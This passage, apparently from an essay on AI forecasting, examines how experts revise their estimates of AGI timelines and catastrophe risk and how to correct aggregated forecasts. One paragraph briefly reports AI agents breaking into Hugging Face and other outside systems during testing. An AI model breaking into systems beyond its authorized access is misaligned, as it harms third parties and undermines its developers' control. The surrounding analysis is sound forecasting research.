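In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which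 puts the expert's unconditional median around 2057. Comparing 2050 with AI Impacts' 2047 would therefore understate the difference by about seven years.

Questions about what other people will think are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first LEAP report after a critic pointed out a mistake over such a question, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An answer of 30% to "what share of the panel will say that AGI exists in 2040?" could mean a 30% chance that nearly everyone will agree it exists, or near certainty that AI will be ambiguous enough to split the panel 30 to 70. If a later survey asked for a plain probability, some people would appear to revise their forecasts when only the question had changed.

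The LEAP comparison of the same 264 people's answers about AI's impact by 2040 has none of these problems. The mean rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, say from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which is a real but small change. Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below, closing about half of the gap. Among the public, the mean rose by only 0.07.

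About 40 people went up by more than one level and about 29 went down. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time, so the evidence of an upward shift comes from the mean, which also reflects many smaller moves. In the same weeks, the panel underestimated how far METR's 80% time horizon would rise by the end of the year. This makes underreaction more likely than overcorrection in the panel's long-run answers too, although nobody can check those until 2040.

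Two measurements nine months apart could also miss a swing. Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029 in August 2025, the end of 2030 in January 2026 and about mid-2029 in April. Someone who checked only in August and April would have seen his median move about half a year earlier. Panelists may likewise have become more skeptical in late 2025 and then changed their minds again.

### Estimates of catastrophe

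The fullest set of catastrophe estimates from before ChatGPT comes from the tournament described in the previous section, which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the forecasts for disasters from any cause by 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and superforecasters put the risk of extinction from it at 0.38%.

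Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. Participants who commented on the results blamed the format. They debated in writing with mostly anonymous teammates, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. One thought strong team identities had encouraged stubbornness. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

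The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they expected much the same events over the following years. Events that both sides expect can't settle their dispute, so stubbornness is not the only explanation for their continued disagreement.

Two groups can read new evidence the same way and both update correctly, yet change their forecasts by very different amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on 22 participants, about 11 on each side, who worked through their disagreement. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 208. If an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the concerned group should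 go from 20% to 33% and the skeptics from 0.12% to 0.24%. The first group moves by 13 points and the second by about a tenth of a point, but their odds still differ by a factor of about 208.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so forecasters' accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement about that risk. The next test is a question that resolves in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

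Wording affects these estimates far more than it affects dates. When the institute asked members of the public to give extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants would be much less susceptible, since experts had existing views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities, but nobody had tested this. A survey that switched from percentages one year to odds the next could show an enormous drop in estimated risk even if nobody's views had changed.

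Estimates from before and after a surprise are scarce. The best known come from AI Impacts, which asked researchers for the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years across the release of ChatGPT. The two answers are compatible if respondents think the danger is the same whenever such machines arrive. The constant median may also hide changes in individual estimates, because people round small probabilities to figures like 1%, 5% and 10%. If 40 of 100 respondents give less than 5%, 30 give exactly 5% and 30 give more, 19 of those at 5% could double their estimates to 10% without changing the median.

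The most recent estimates come from LEAP's survey of May 19 to June 10, 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, in two scenarios for 2030: a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

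| Group and year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median views of LEAP experts imply an overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 of between 2% and 10%, below the 12% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. This difference probably comes from who was surveyed rather than from experts becoming less worried, since AI progressed faster than expected over those four years. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, while the LEAP panel draws more widely on industry, economics and policy. These figures don't show whether any individual became more or less worried.

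The LEAP survey came after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release that spring, and some panelists cited that decision as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict. The survey gives no earlier answers to the same questions, so the effect of Mythos on catastrophe estimates is unknown. It also ended just before several incidents that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the attack in August. Anthropic's September assessment describes four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. Asking the same panelists the LEAP questions again would show how much these events changed their answers.

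Published reactions don't fill the gap. The AI Futures Project's August update came a month after the Hugging Face break-in and doesn't list it among the reasons for its new dates. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. That warning doesn't give a probability, so it can't be compared with an earlier estimate to measure a revision.

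### What would count as overcorrection about catastrophe

The LEAP figures provide a rough standard for how much a new model should change forecasts of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and we ignore the cases in between, every 10-point rise in the chance of rapid progress should add 0.8 points to the chance of catastrophe. An expert who raises her chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% after an impressive release should raise her chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. If she raises it to 15%, faster progress alone can't explain the change, because her earlier forecast was only 10% even if rapid progress were certain. She must also have come to see rapid progress as more dangerous, and she should be able to say what evidence changed her mind.

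An AI incident can be a reason to raise or lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Break-ins by AI agents are evidence that developers can't fully control them, which should raise the estimate. But some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who had expected governments to ignore such incidents might reasonably become less worried if they responded strongly. Forecasters who move in opposite directions after the same incident may be weighing these two effects differently.

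A skeptic's revision is easiest to check in odds. Going from 0.12% to 5% after one break-in multiplies the odds by about 44, which means treating the break-in as 44 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is hard to defend if careless testing would produce break-ins in either world. Doubt about the original 0.12% could justify part of the increase. Suppose the skeptic was 95% sure of an argument that implies a 0.02% chance and gave the other 5% to an argument that implies 2%, for a total of 0.12%. If a break-in is five times as likely when the second argument is sound, that argument's weight rises to about 21% and her estimate to about 0.43%, which is more than three times her original estimate but far below 5%.

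Hysteresis would show up as estimates that rise after an incident and stay high through years without a serious event. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, including 15.5 points, a quarter of the total, for an event by 2031. If no such event happens by then, the estimate should fall to about 55%, which is the remaining 46.5 points divided by the 84.5% chance of reaching 2031 without one. A forecaster who raised her estimate after the summer of 2026 and keeps it there through five years without a serious event needs some other reason for worry. Rising capabilities might well be one, so researchers testing for hysteresis would have to ask the same people, in the same words, about both the risk and the speed of progress.

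## Correcting for these distortions when combining forecasts

Correcting errors in a group's average forecast requires some idea of their size and direction, but forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe have almost no track record from which to estimate them. A correction based on one memorable miss can easily be an overcorrection itself. The most useful methods are therefore those that need little or no track record.

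### Averaging log-odds and extremizing

The usual way to combine probabilities is to take their mean. Another way is to average the forecasters' log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), multiply the result by a factor a, and turn it back into a probability. This is the same as

combined odds = (geometric mean of the individual odds)^a

where the geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product. If five forecasters give 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%, the mean is 25%. Averaging log-odds gives about 23%, and a = 2 then pushes the answer down to about 8.5%. Pushing an average away from 50% like this is known as extremizing.

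*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives good arguments for extremizing, which means moving a combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each has a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each correctly says 60%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the ratios, get odds of about 3.4 to 1 and say 77%. Raising the group's average odds to the power a = 3 gives the same answer. Random errors are another reason to extremize. If the right forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most 1 point too high but many points too low, so errors pull the mean toward 50%, though they don't pull the median in the same way.

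Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions about international events. They looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score, where lower is better:

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best value of a | Score without extremizing | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
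| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Experts needed less extremizing, presumably because each already had more of the available information. The gains are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose a to fit the same questions they scored. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that a is an extra free parameter, which an analyst can overfit to past questions. In other data, Baron and colleagues found that the best a was below 1, probably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

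After a striking AI model release, forecasters may all overreact to the same evidence. Suppose a group starts at 50% and everyone sees the same result, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The right forecast is 75%, but everyone overreacts with c = 1.5 and says 84%. Extremizing with a = 2 raises this to 96%. The forecasters had no separate information to pool, so extremizing only magnified their shared mistake. The right value here is a = 2/3, which brings the forecast back to 75%.

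Underreaction can be just as much of a problem. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Extremizing with a = 2 would have lowered their forecast to about 0.06%.

For rare events, the choice of center matters even more than the choice of a. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the average away from the base rate rather than from 50%. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, the base rate is 2% and a = 2, extremizing away from 50% gives 1.2%, while extremizing away from the base rate gives 38%. Nobody has an agreed base rate for an AI catastrophe, so extremizing can give almost any answer depending on the base rate chosen.

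The same paper's method made average forecasts less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. This happened much more often when some forecasters were above the base rate and others below it. For AI questions where everyone reads the same news, I would leave *a* at 1 unless a record of resolved questions supports another value.

### Adding back the predictable error

The error-on-revision coefficient b leads directly to a correction. If past errors have averaged b times the revision, the best guess at the outcome is

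corrected forecast = forecast + b × revision

Suppose a group's median AGI year moves from 2040 to 2032, a revision of −8 years. In the growth example in the section on economic forecasts, b was −0.33 for each individual and +0.67 for the consensus, because each forecaster overreacts to her own information and misses everyone else's. With b = −0.33, the corrected date is 2032 + 2.7, or about 2034.7. With b = +0.67, it is 2032 − 5.3, or about 2026.7. The corrections go in opposite directions, and the resulting dates are eight years apart, the size of the original revision.

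The earlier answer is also impossible, because it means the autumn of 2026, which has passed without AGI. The formula ignores the fact that AGI can't arrive in the past. One repair is to correct the waiting time instead of the date:

corrected wait = new wait × (new wait / old wait)^b

At the start of 2027, the median wait in the example has fallen from 13 years to 5. With b = +0.67, the corrected wait is 2.6 years, which gives a date of 2029.6. This version can never give a date in the past, but strictly, b should also come from a regression on waiting times.

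A coefficient estimated from a few surprises also needs shrinking toward zero. The standard multiplier is

T² / (T² + s²)

where T is the typical size of true coefficients and s is the standard error of the estimate. With the spread of errors and revisions that Bordalo and colleagues found for nominal GDP, four surprises give s = 2.4/√4, or 1.2. If true coefficients are typically about 0.7 in size, the multiplier is 0.49/(0.49 + 1.44), or about 0.25.

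| Coefficient | Corrected date | Corrected date using waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33, individuals | 2034.7 | 2033.9 |
| +0.67, consensus | 2026.7 | 2029.6 |
| −0.33 × 0.25 | 2032.7 | 2032.4 |
| +0.67 × 0.25 | 2030.7 | 2031.3 |

Shrinking cuts the disagreement from eight years to two, and the shrinkage could easily be stronger. If true coefficients are typically 0.3 in size, which is closer to those for individual economic forecasts, the multiplier is about 0.06 and the correction for individuals is less than two months. Because we have only four surprises, the sensible correction to the 2032 forecast is small, and we don't know its direction.

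Although the example corrects a group's median, −0.33 is a better guess than the consensus coefficient if the members all react to the same model releases. Nobody has estimated b for AGI dates. Correcting each person first and then averaging doesn't avoid the problem, because individual overreactions can make the consensus more accurate, as they did in the growth example.

### Whether the last error helps with the next forecast

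A regression on a complete forecast record uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, ran a fairer test on US economic forecasts. At each date they estimated the correction from earlier data only, starting with 40 quarters, and applied it to the next forecast. They then compared the squared errors of the corrected and uncorrected forecasts. Most of the corrections would have made the errors larger. Eva and Winkler think the main reason is that biases change over time, so a forecaster would have to predict how her bias will change as well as measure it.

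Other work on the same Philadelphia survey suggests the same. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) finds that past forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP were clearly biased, but the bias kept changing, so it was hard to use it to improve later forecasts. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* tests whether the relationship between errors in inflation forecasts and revisions to them stayed constant from 1970 to 2021, and concludes that forecasters do not keep making the same errors. These economists had decades of quarterly results, while someone correcting AI forecasts has a few years of results from a field that is changing faster.

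Eva and Winkler did find two lasting biases. The first was that individual forecasts were consistently too spread out around the consensus, which suggests that individuals should move partway toward the group's average. The second was a steady average error in interest rate forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues found that these forecasts were usually too high, probably because rates fell for decades and forecasters only partly adjusted.

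AI forecasters who keep underestimating benchmark scores may have a steady bias, which would be the most promising distortion to correct. But the bias could end abruptly. A rule that lowered every interest rate forecast would have worked for decades and then failed in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) proposes a simpler rule of adding half of the group's last error to its next forecast. It illustrates the rule with two statistical models that forecast monthly air travel in 1953. The better model had a mean squared error of 188. Averaging the two models' forecasts cut this to 150, and adding half of the last error cut it to 103. The rule still overcorrected in some months. April's average forecast was 20 too low, so the rule raised May's by 10, but May's was already 3 too high and became 13 too high.

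On the Philadelphia survey, a correction of about half was a good starting point for short-range forecasts. The gain largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, and also when the latest known error was an old one. Most AI benchmark questions look a year ahead, so the rule should do little for them. The Hypermind contests allow a rough check, using the 2022 misses to correct the forecasts for 2023:

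| Benchmark | Miss in 2022 | Forecast for 2023 | Forecast plus half the miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 37.6 points too low | 64.1% | 82.9% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 10.4 points too low | 72.5% | 77.7% | 86.4% |

The rule would have improved the MMLU forecast, but it would have changed the MATH forecast from 5.5 points too low to 13 points too high. The average miss on the two benchmarks would have risen from about 10 points to 11. Minerva's jump on MATH was unusually large, and the forecasters had already raised their forecasts because of it.

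### Recalibrating on past results

Recalibration replaces a forecast with the frequency at which similar forecasts have come true. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks experts for the probability of events that would harm it. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 such events. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened.

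Little fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' probabilities to what happened, then used it to adjust the forecasts. The table gives the average squared error. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| | Individual forecasts | Median of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| After recalibration | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The curve sharply lowered forecasts near 50% but hardly changed those already close to certain. Only 1 of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, but 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. Recalibration therefore cut the forecast probability that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian by mid-2025 from 50% to 14%.

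The score of 0.10 apparently comes from the same events that shaped the curve, so the gain on new events will likely be smaller. Little thinks the outcomes of the 69 events were almost certainly correlated, so they amount to fewer than 69 independent tests.

A curve fitted to a calmer period could also lower experts' forecasts too far in a turbulent one. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 11 of the 37 possible threats to democracy that Metaculus was tracking for 2025–26 (30%) had happened by August 2026, with more than four months left. The comparison with Little's list is loose, because the lists differ and four of the events had happened before Metaculus opened the questions.

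AI forecasting systems build up a track record much faster than people do. In a Metaculus (2026) tournament from January to April 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions. When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from two earlier quarterly tournaments, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. These gains are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

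Forecasts of AI progress have no comparable record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on the four resolved AI questions. An analyst might correct for this by multiplying the superforecasters' odds by about 9, which would turn 9.7% into 50%. The same multiplier would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 0.38% to about 3.4%, based on four related outcomes, none of which concerned danger. The superforecasters also overestimated how fast machines would capture carbon dioxide, so a general correction for underestimating technology would have made that forecast worse.

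### Separating bias, information and noise

Recalibration can reduce an error without identifying its source. The statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues developed a model that divides forecasting error into three parts, using data from the Good Judgment Project. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, and lack of information is a failure to pick up signals related to the outcome. They found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

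Averaging forecasts reduces random errors but not an overreaction that all the forecasters share. Suppose 25 forecasters all overreact to a model release by 12 points, and each also has independent random errors of about 10 points. An individual's average squared error is 144 + 100 = 244. For the group's mean it is 144 + 100/25 = 148. Adding another 1,000 forecasters would lower it only to about 144, the part due to the shared overreaction.

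Surveyors can measure noise in forecasts before the outcome is known by asking the same people the same question twice within a few weeks, while little has happened. They can't measure bias until they know the outcome. So for AGI forecasts, they can estimate the error that averaging already removes, but not the error that a correction would have to remove.

An alternative is to give more weight to people who update well. Baron and colleagues' combined forecasts improved when they weighted forecasts by self-rated expertise and ignored people with the lowest ratings. In the data they used to fit a, they also multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day since its author had last revised it, so after five days an unrevised forecast counted about 8% as much as a new one. Weighting by recency works well against anchoring, because people who have stopped paying attention soon have little effect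 on the average. But immediately after a surprise, it puts most of the weight on whoever reacted first, which could exaggerate an overreaction.

An analyst could also weight forecasters by their revision habits, which Atanasov and colleagues suggested using to identify good forecasters, but this would favor the wrong people when the evidence justifies a large revision. Weighting forecasters by how well the size of their revisions matched the evidence on resolved questions would be safer, but it needs far more data.

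A weighting scheme is worth using only if it beats a simple average, and surprisingly few do. Liu and Vasnev describe it as a long-standing puzzle in economic forecasting that carefully estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. Weights estimated from a few dozen AI forecasters and a handful of outcomes would mostly reflect luck.

### Writing down the revision before the event

A forecaster can avoid fitting a correction to a past miss by deciding how she will react before the event happens. She writes down the chance of the event and what her forecast will be if it happens and if it doesn't. The forecaster in the first section was at 10%, and her laboratory result had a 24% chance of being positive. Her plan should be:

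- if the result is positive, go to 25%
- if it isn't, go to about 5%

The average of her two planned forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal her present forecast, and it does, at 10%. If she had planned to move to 40% on a positive result and stay at 10% otherwise, the average would be about 17%, and she would know before any news arrived that one of her numbers was wrong.

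Suppose the result is positive and she goes to 37%, 12 points above her plan. Either she has overreacted or she has learned something the plan left out, such as how easily the laboratory got the result. She can check which by trying to write the reason down. The plan can also include a reversal, such as returning to 10% if other laboratories fail to reproduce the result. If she is still at 16% after that, she has evidence of hysteresis in her own forecasts.

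Planned revisions to dates have to balance in the same way. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a report like the one METR published in November, and expected it to bring her mean date forward by two years. She should then have planned to move that date about one month later if no such report came. If the AI Futures Project had written down a planned revision in August, readers could now compare it with the revision its forecasters made.

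McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find the events most worth planning for. A conditional tree is a simplified network of forecasting questions in which the answer to each question changes the probability of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on AI risk. Twenty-one AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023 (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

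Metaculus then opened the exercise to the public. It published the final question with the four nearer-term questions that the study had found most informative. Each of those four also has a conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't.

One measure of how informative a question is is the squared movement the forecaster expects in her forecast when the question resolves. For the 10% forecaster, the laboratory result has an expected squared movement of 0.24 × 15² + 0.76 × 4.7², or about 71. A dramatic event that has a 1% chance of happening and would take her to 60% has an expected squared movement of only about 25, because it almost certainly won't happen. A surveyor who wants to learn how people update should therefore choose events that could plausibly go either way within a year or two, even if they are less exciting.

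People answering a conditional question may forget the assumption and give the chance that both events happen. Bright Line Watch asked experts to assume that the Justice Department had announced an investigation of a prominent opposition figure, and to give the chance that it would file charges. Their average answer was 79%, while the chance of both an investigation and charges was only about 39%. Bright Line Watch suspects that some human and AI forecasters in its survey made this kind of mistake, and one AI forecaster's written reasoning contained it. The group also suspects that the experts' usual pessimism affected their conditional forecasts, but it had no past conditional forecasts to calibrate them with.

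Events also seldom match a forecast's condition exactly. A forecaster may have planned for a clear measurement of an AI speedup and then get an estimate based on documents she can't see. She should revise less than she planned, but it is hard to say how much less. The plan can also be wrong, since someone anchored on her old view will probably write down revisions that are too small. Conditional forecasts therefore test whether people react as they intended, not whether they react correctly. But the plan isn't adjusted after a miss, so it can't be an overcorrection in the way that a correction fitted to past misses can.

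### Asking the same people again, later

A surveyor can also change when she collects forecasts and from whom, instead of adjusting them afterward. She should compare answers from the same people, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel, because changes in who answers can look like changes of mind. For example, Little found that experts who had answered only one or two of Bright Line Watch's surveys were the most pessimistic and least accurate, while those who had answered ten or more were less pessimistic. If the occasional respondents drop out, the average forecast becomes more optimistic even if nobody has revised a forecast.

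Waiting before the next survey helps whether forecasters overreacted or underreacted, and it is the only one of these corrections that doesn't require knowing which they did. If AI forecasters corrected themselves as fast as the economists in Kelly and colleagues' study, a 12-point overreaction would shrink to about 5 points after six months. A group that had underreacted would have had those six months to catch up.

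Its drawback is that more news arrives in the meantime. AI forecasters had major news to absorb in February, April, July and November 2026, so a panel surveyed six months after one surprise would be reacting to the next. Some panelists might also have made no correction by then, like about a quarter of those economists.

A better design is to ask the panel immediately after a surprise and again after three and six months, and to include some questions that the surprise doesn't affect. If an AI coding release also moves people's forecasts of progress in climate technology, the change probably reflects their mood rather than their reading of the evidence. Anyone who needs a number immediately could average the forecasts from before and after the surprise, but this is a crude form of shrinkage that discards half of the revision even when all of it was justified.

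### When forecasters have already corrected themselves

Corrections based on past errors assume that forecasters will keep making them. But forecasters read about their mistakes, and many make their own adjustments. Suppose the forecaster who started at 10% knows that she tends to overreact, so she publishes the correct 25% instead of the 37% she is inclined to give. An analyst who has measured her old habit then corrects for it again. He shrinks her reaction with an exponent of 2/3, which reduces the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 2.1, and gets 19%. British pollsters made a similar double correction in 2017.

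The analyst can detect this only if he knows which adjustments the published number already includes. A survey could ask each forecaster for an estimate before any allowance for past mistakes, and then for the size of the allowance. Kokotajlo's note about leaning toward later dates out of caution would have been more useful if he had included the size of that adjustment.
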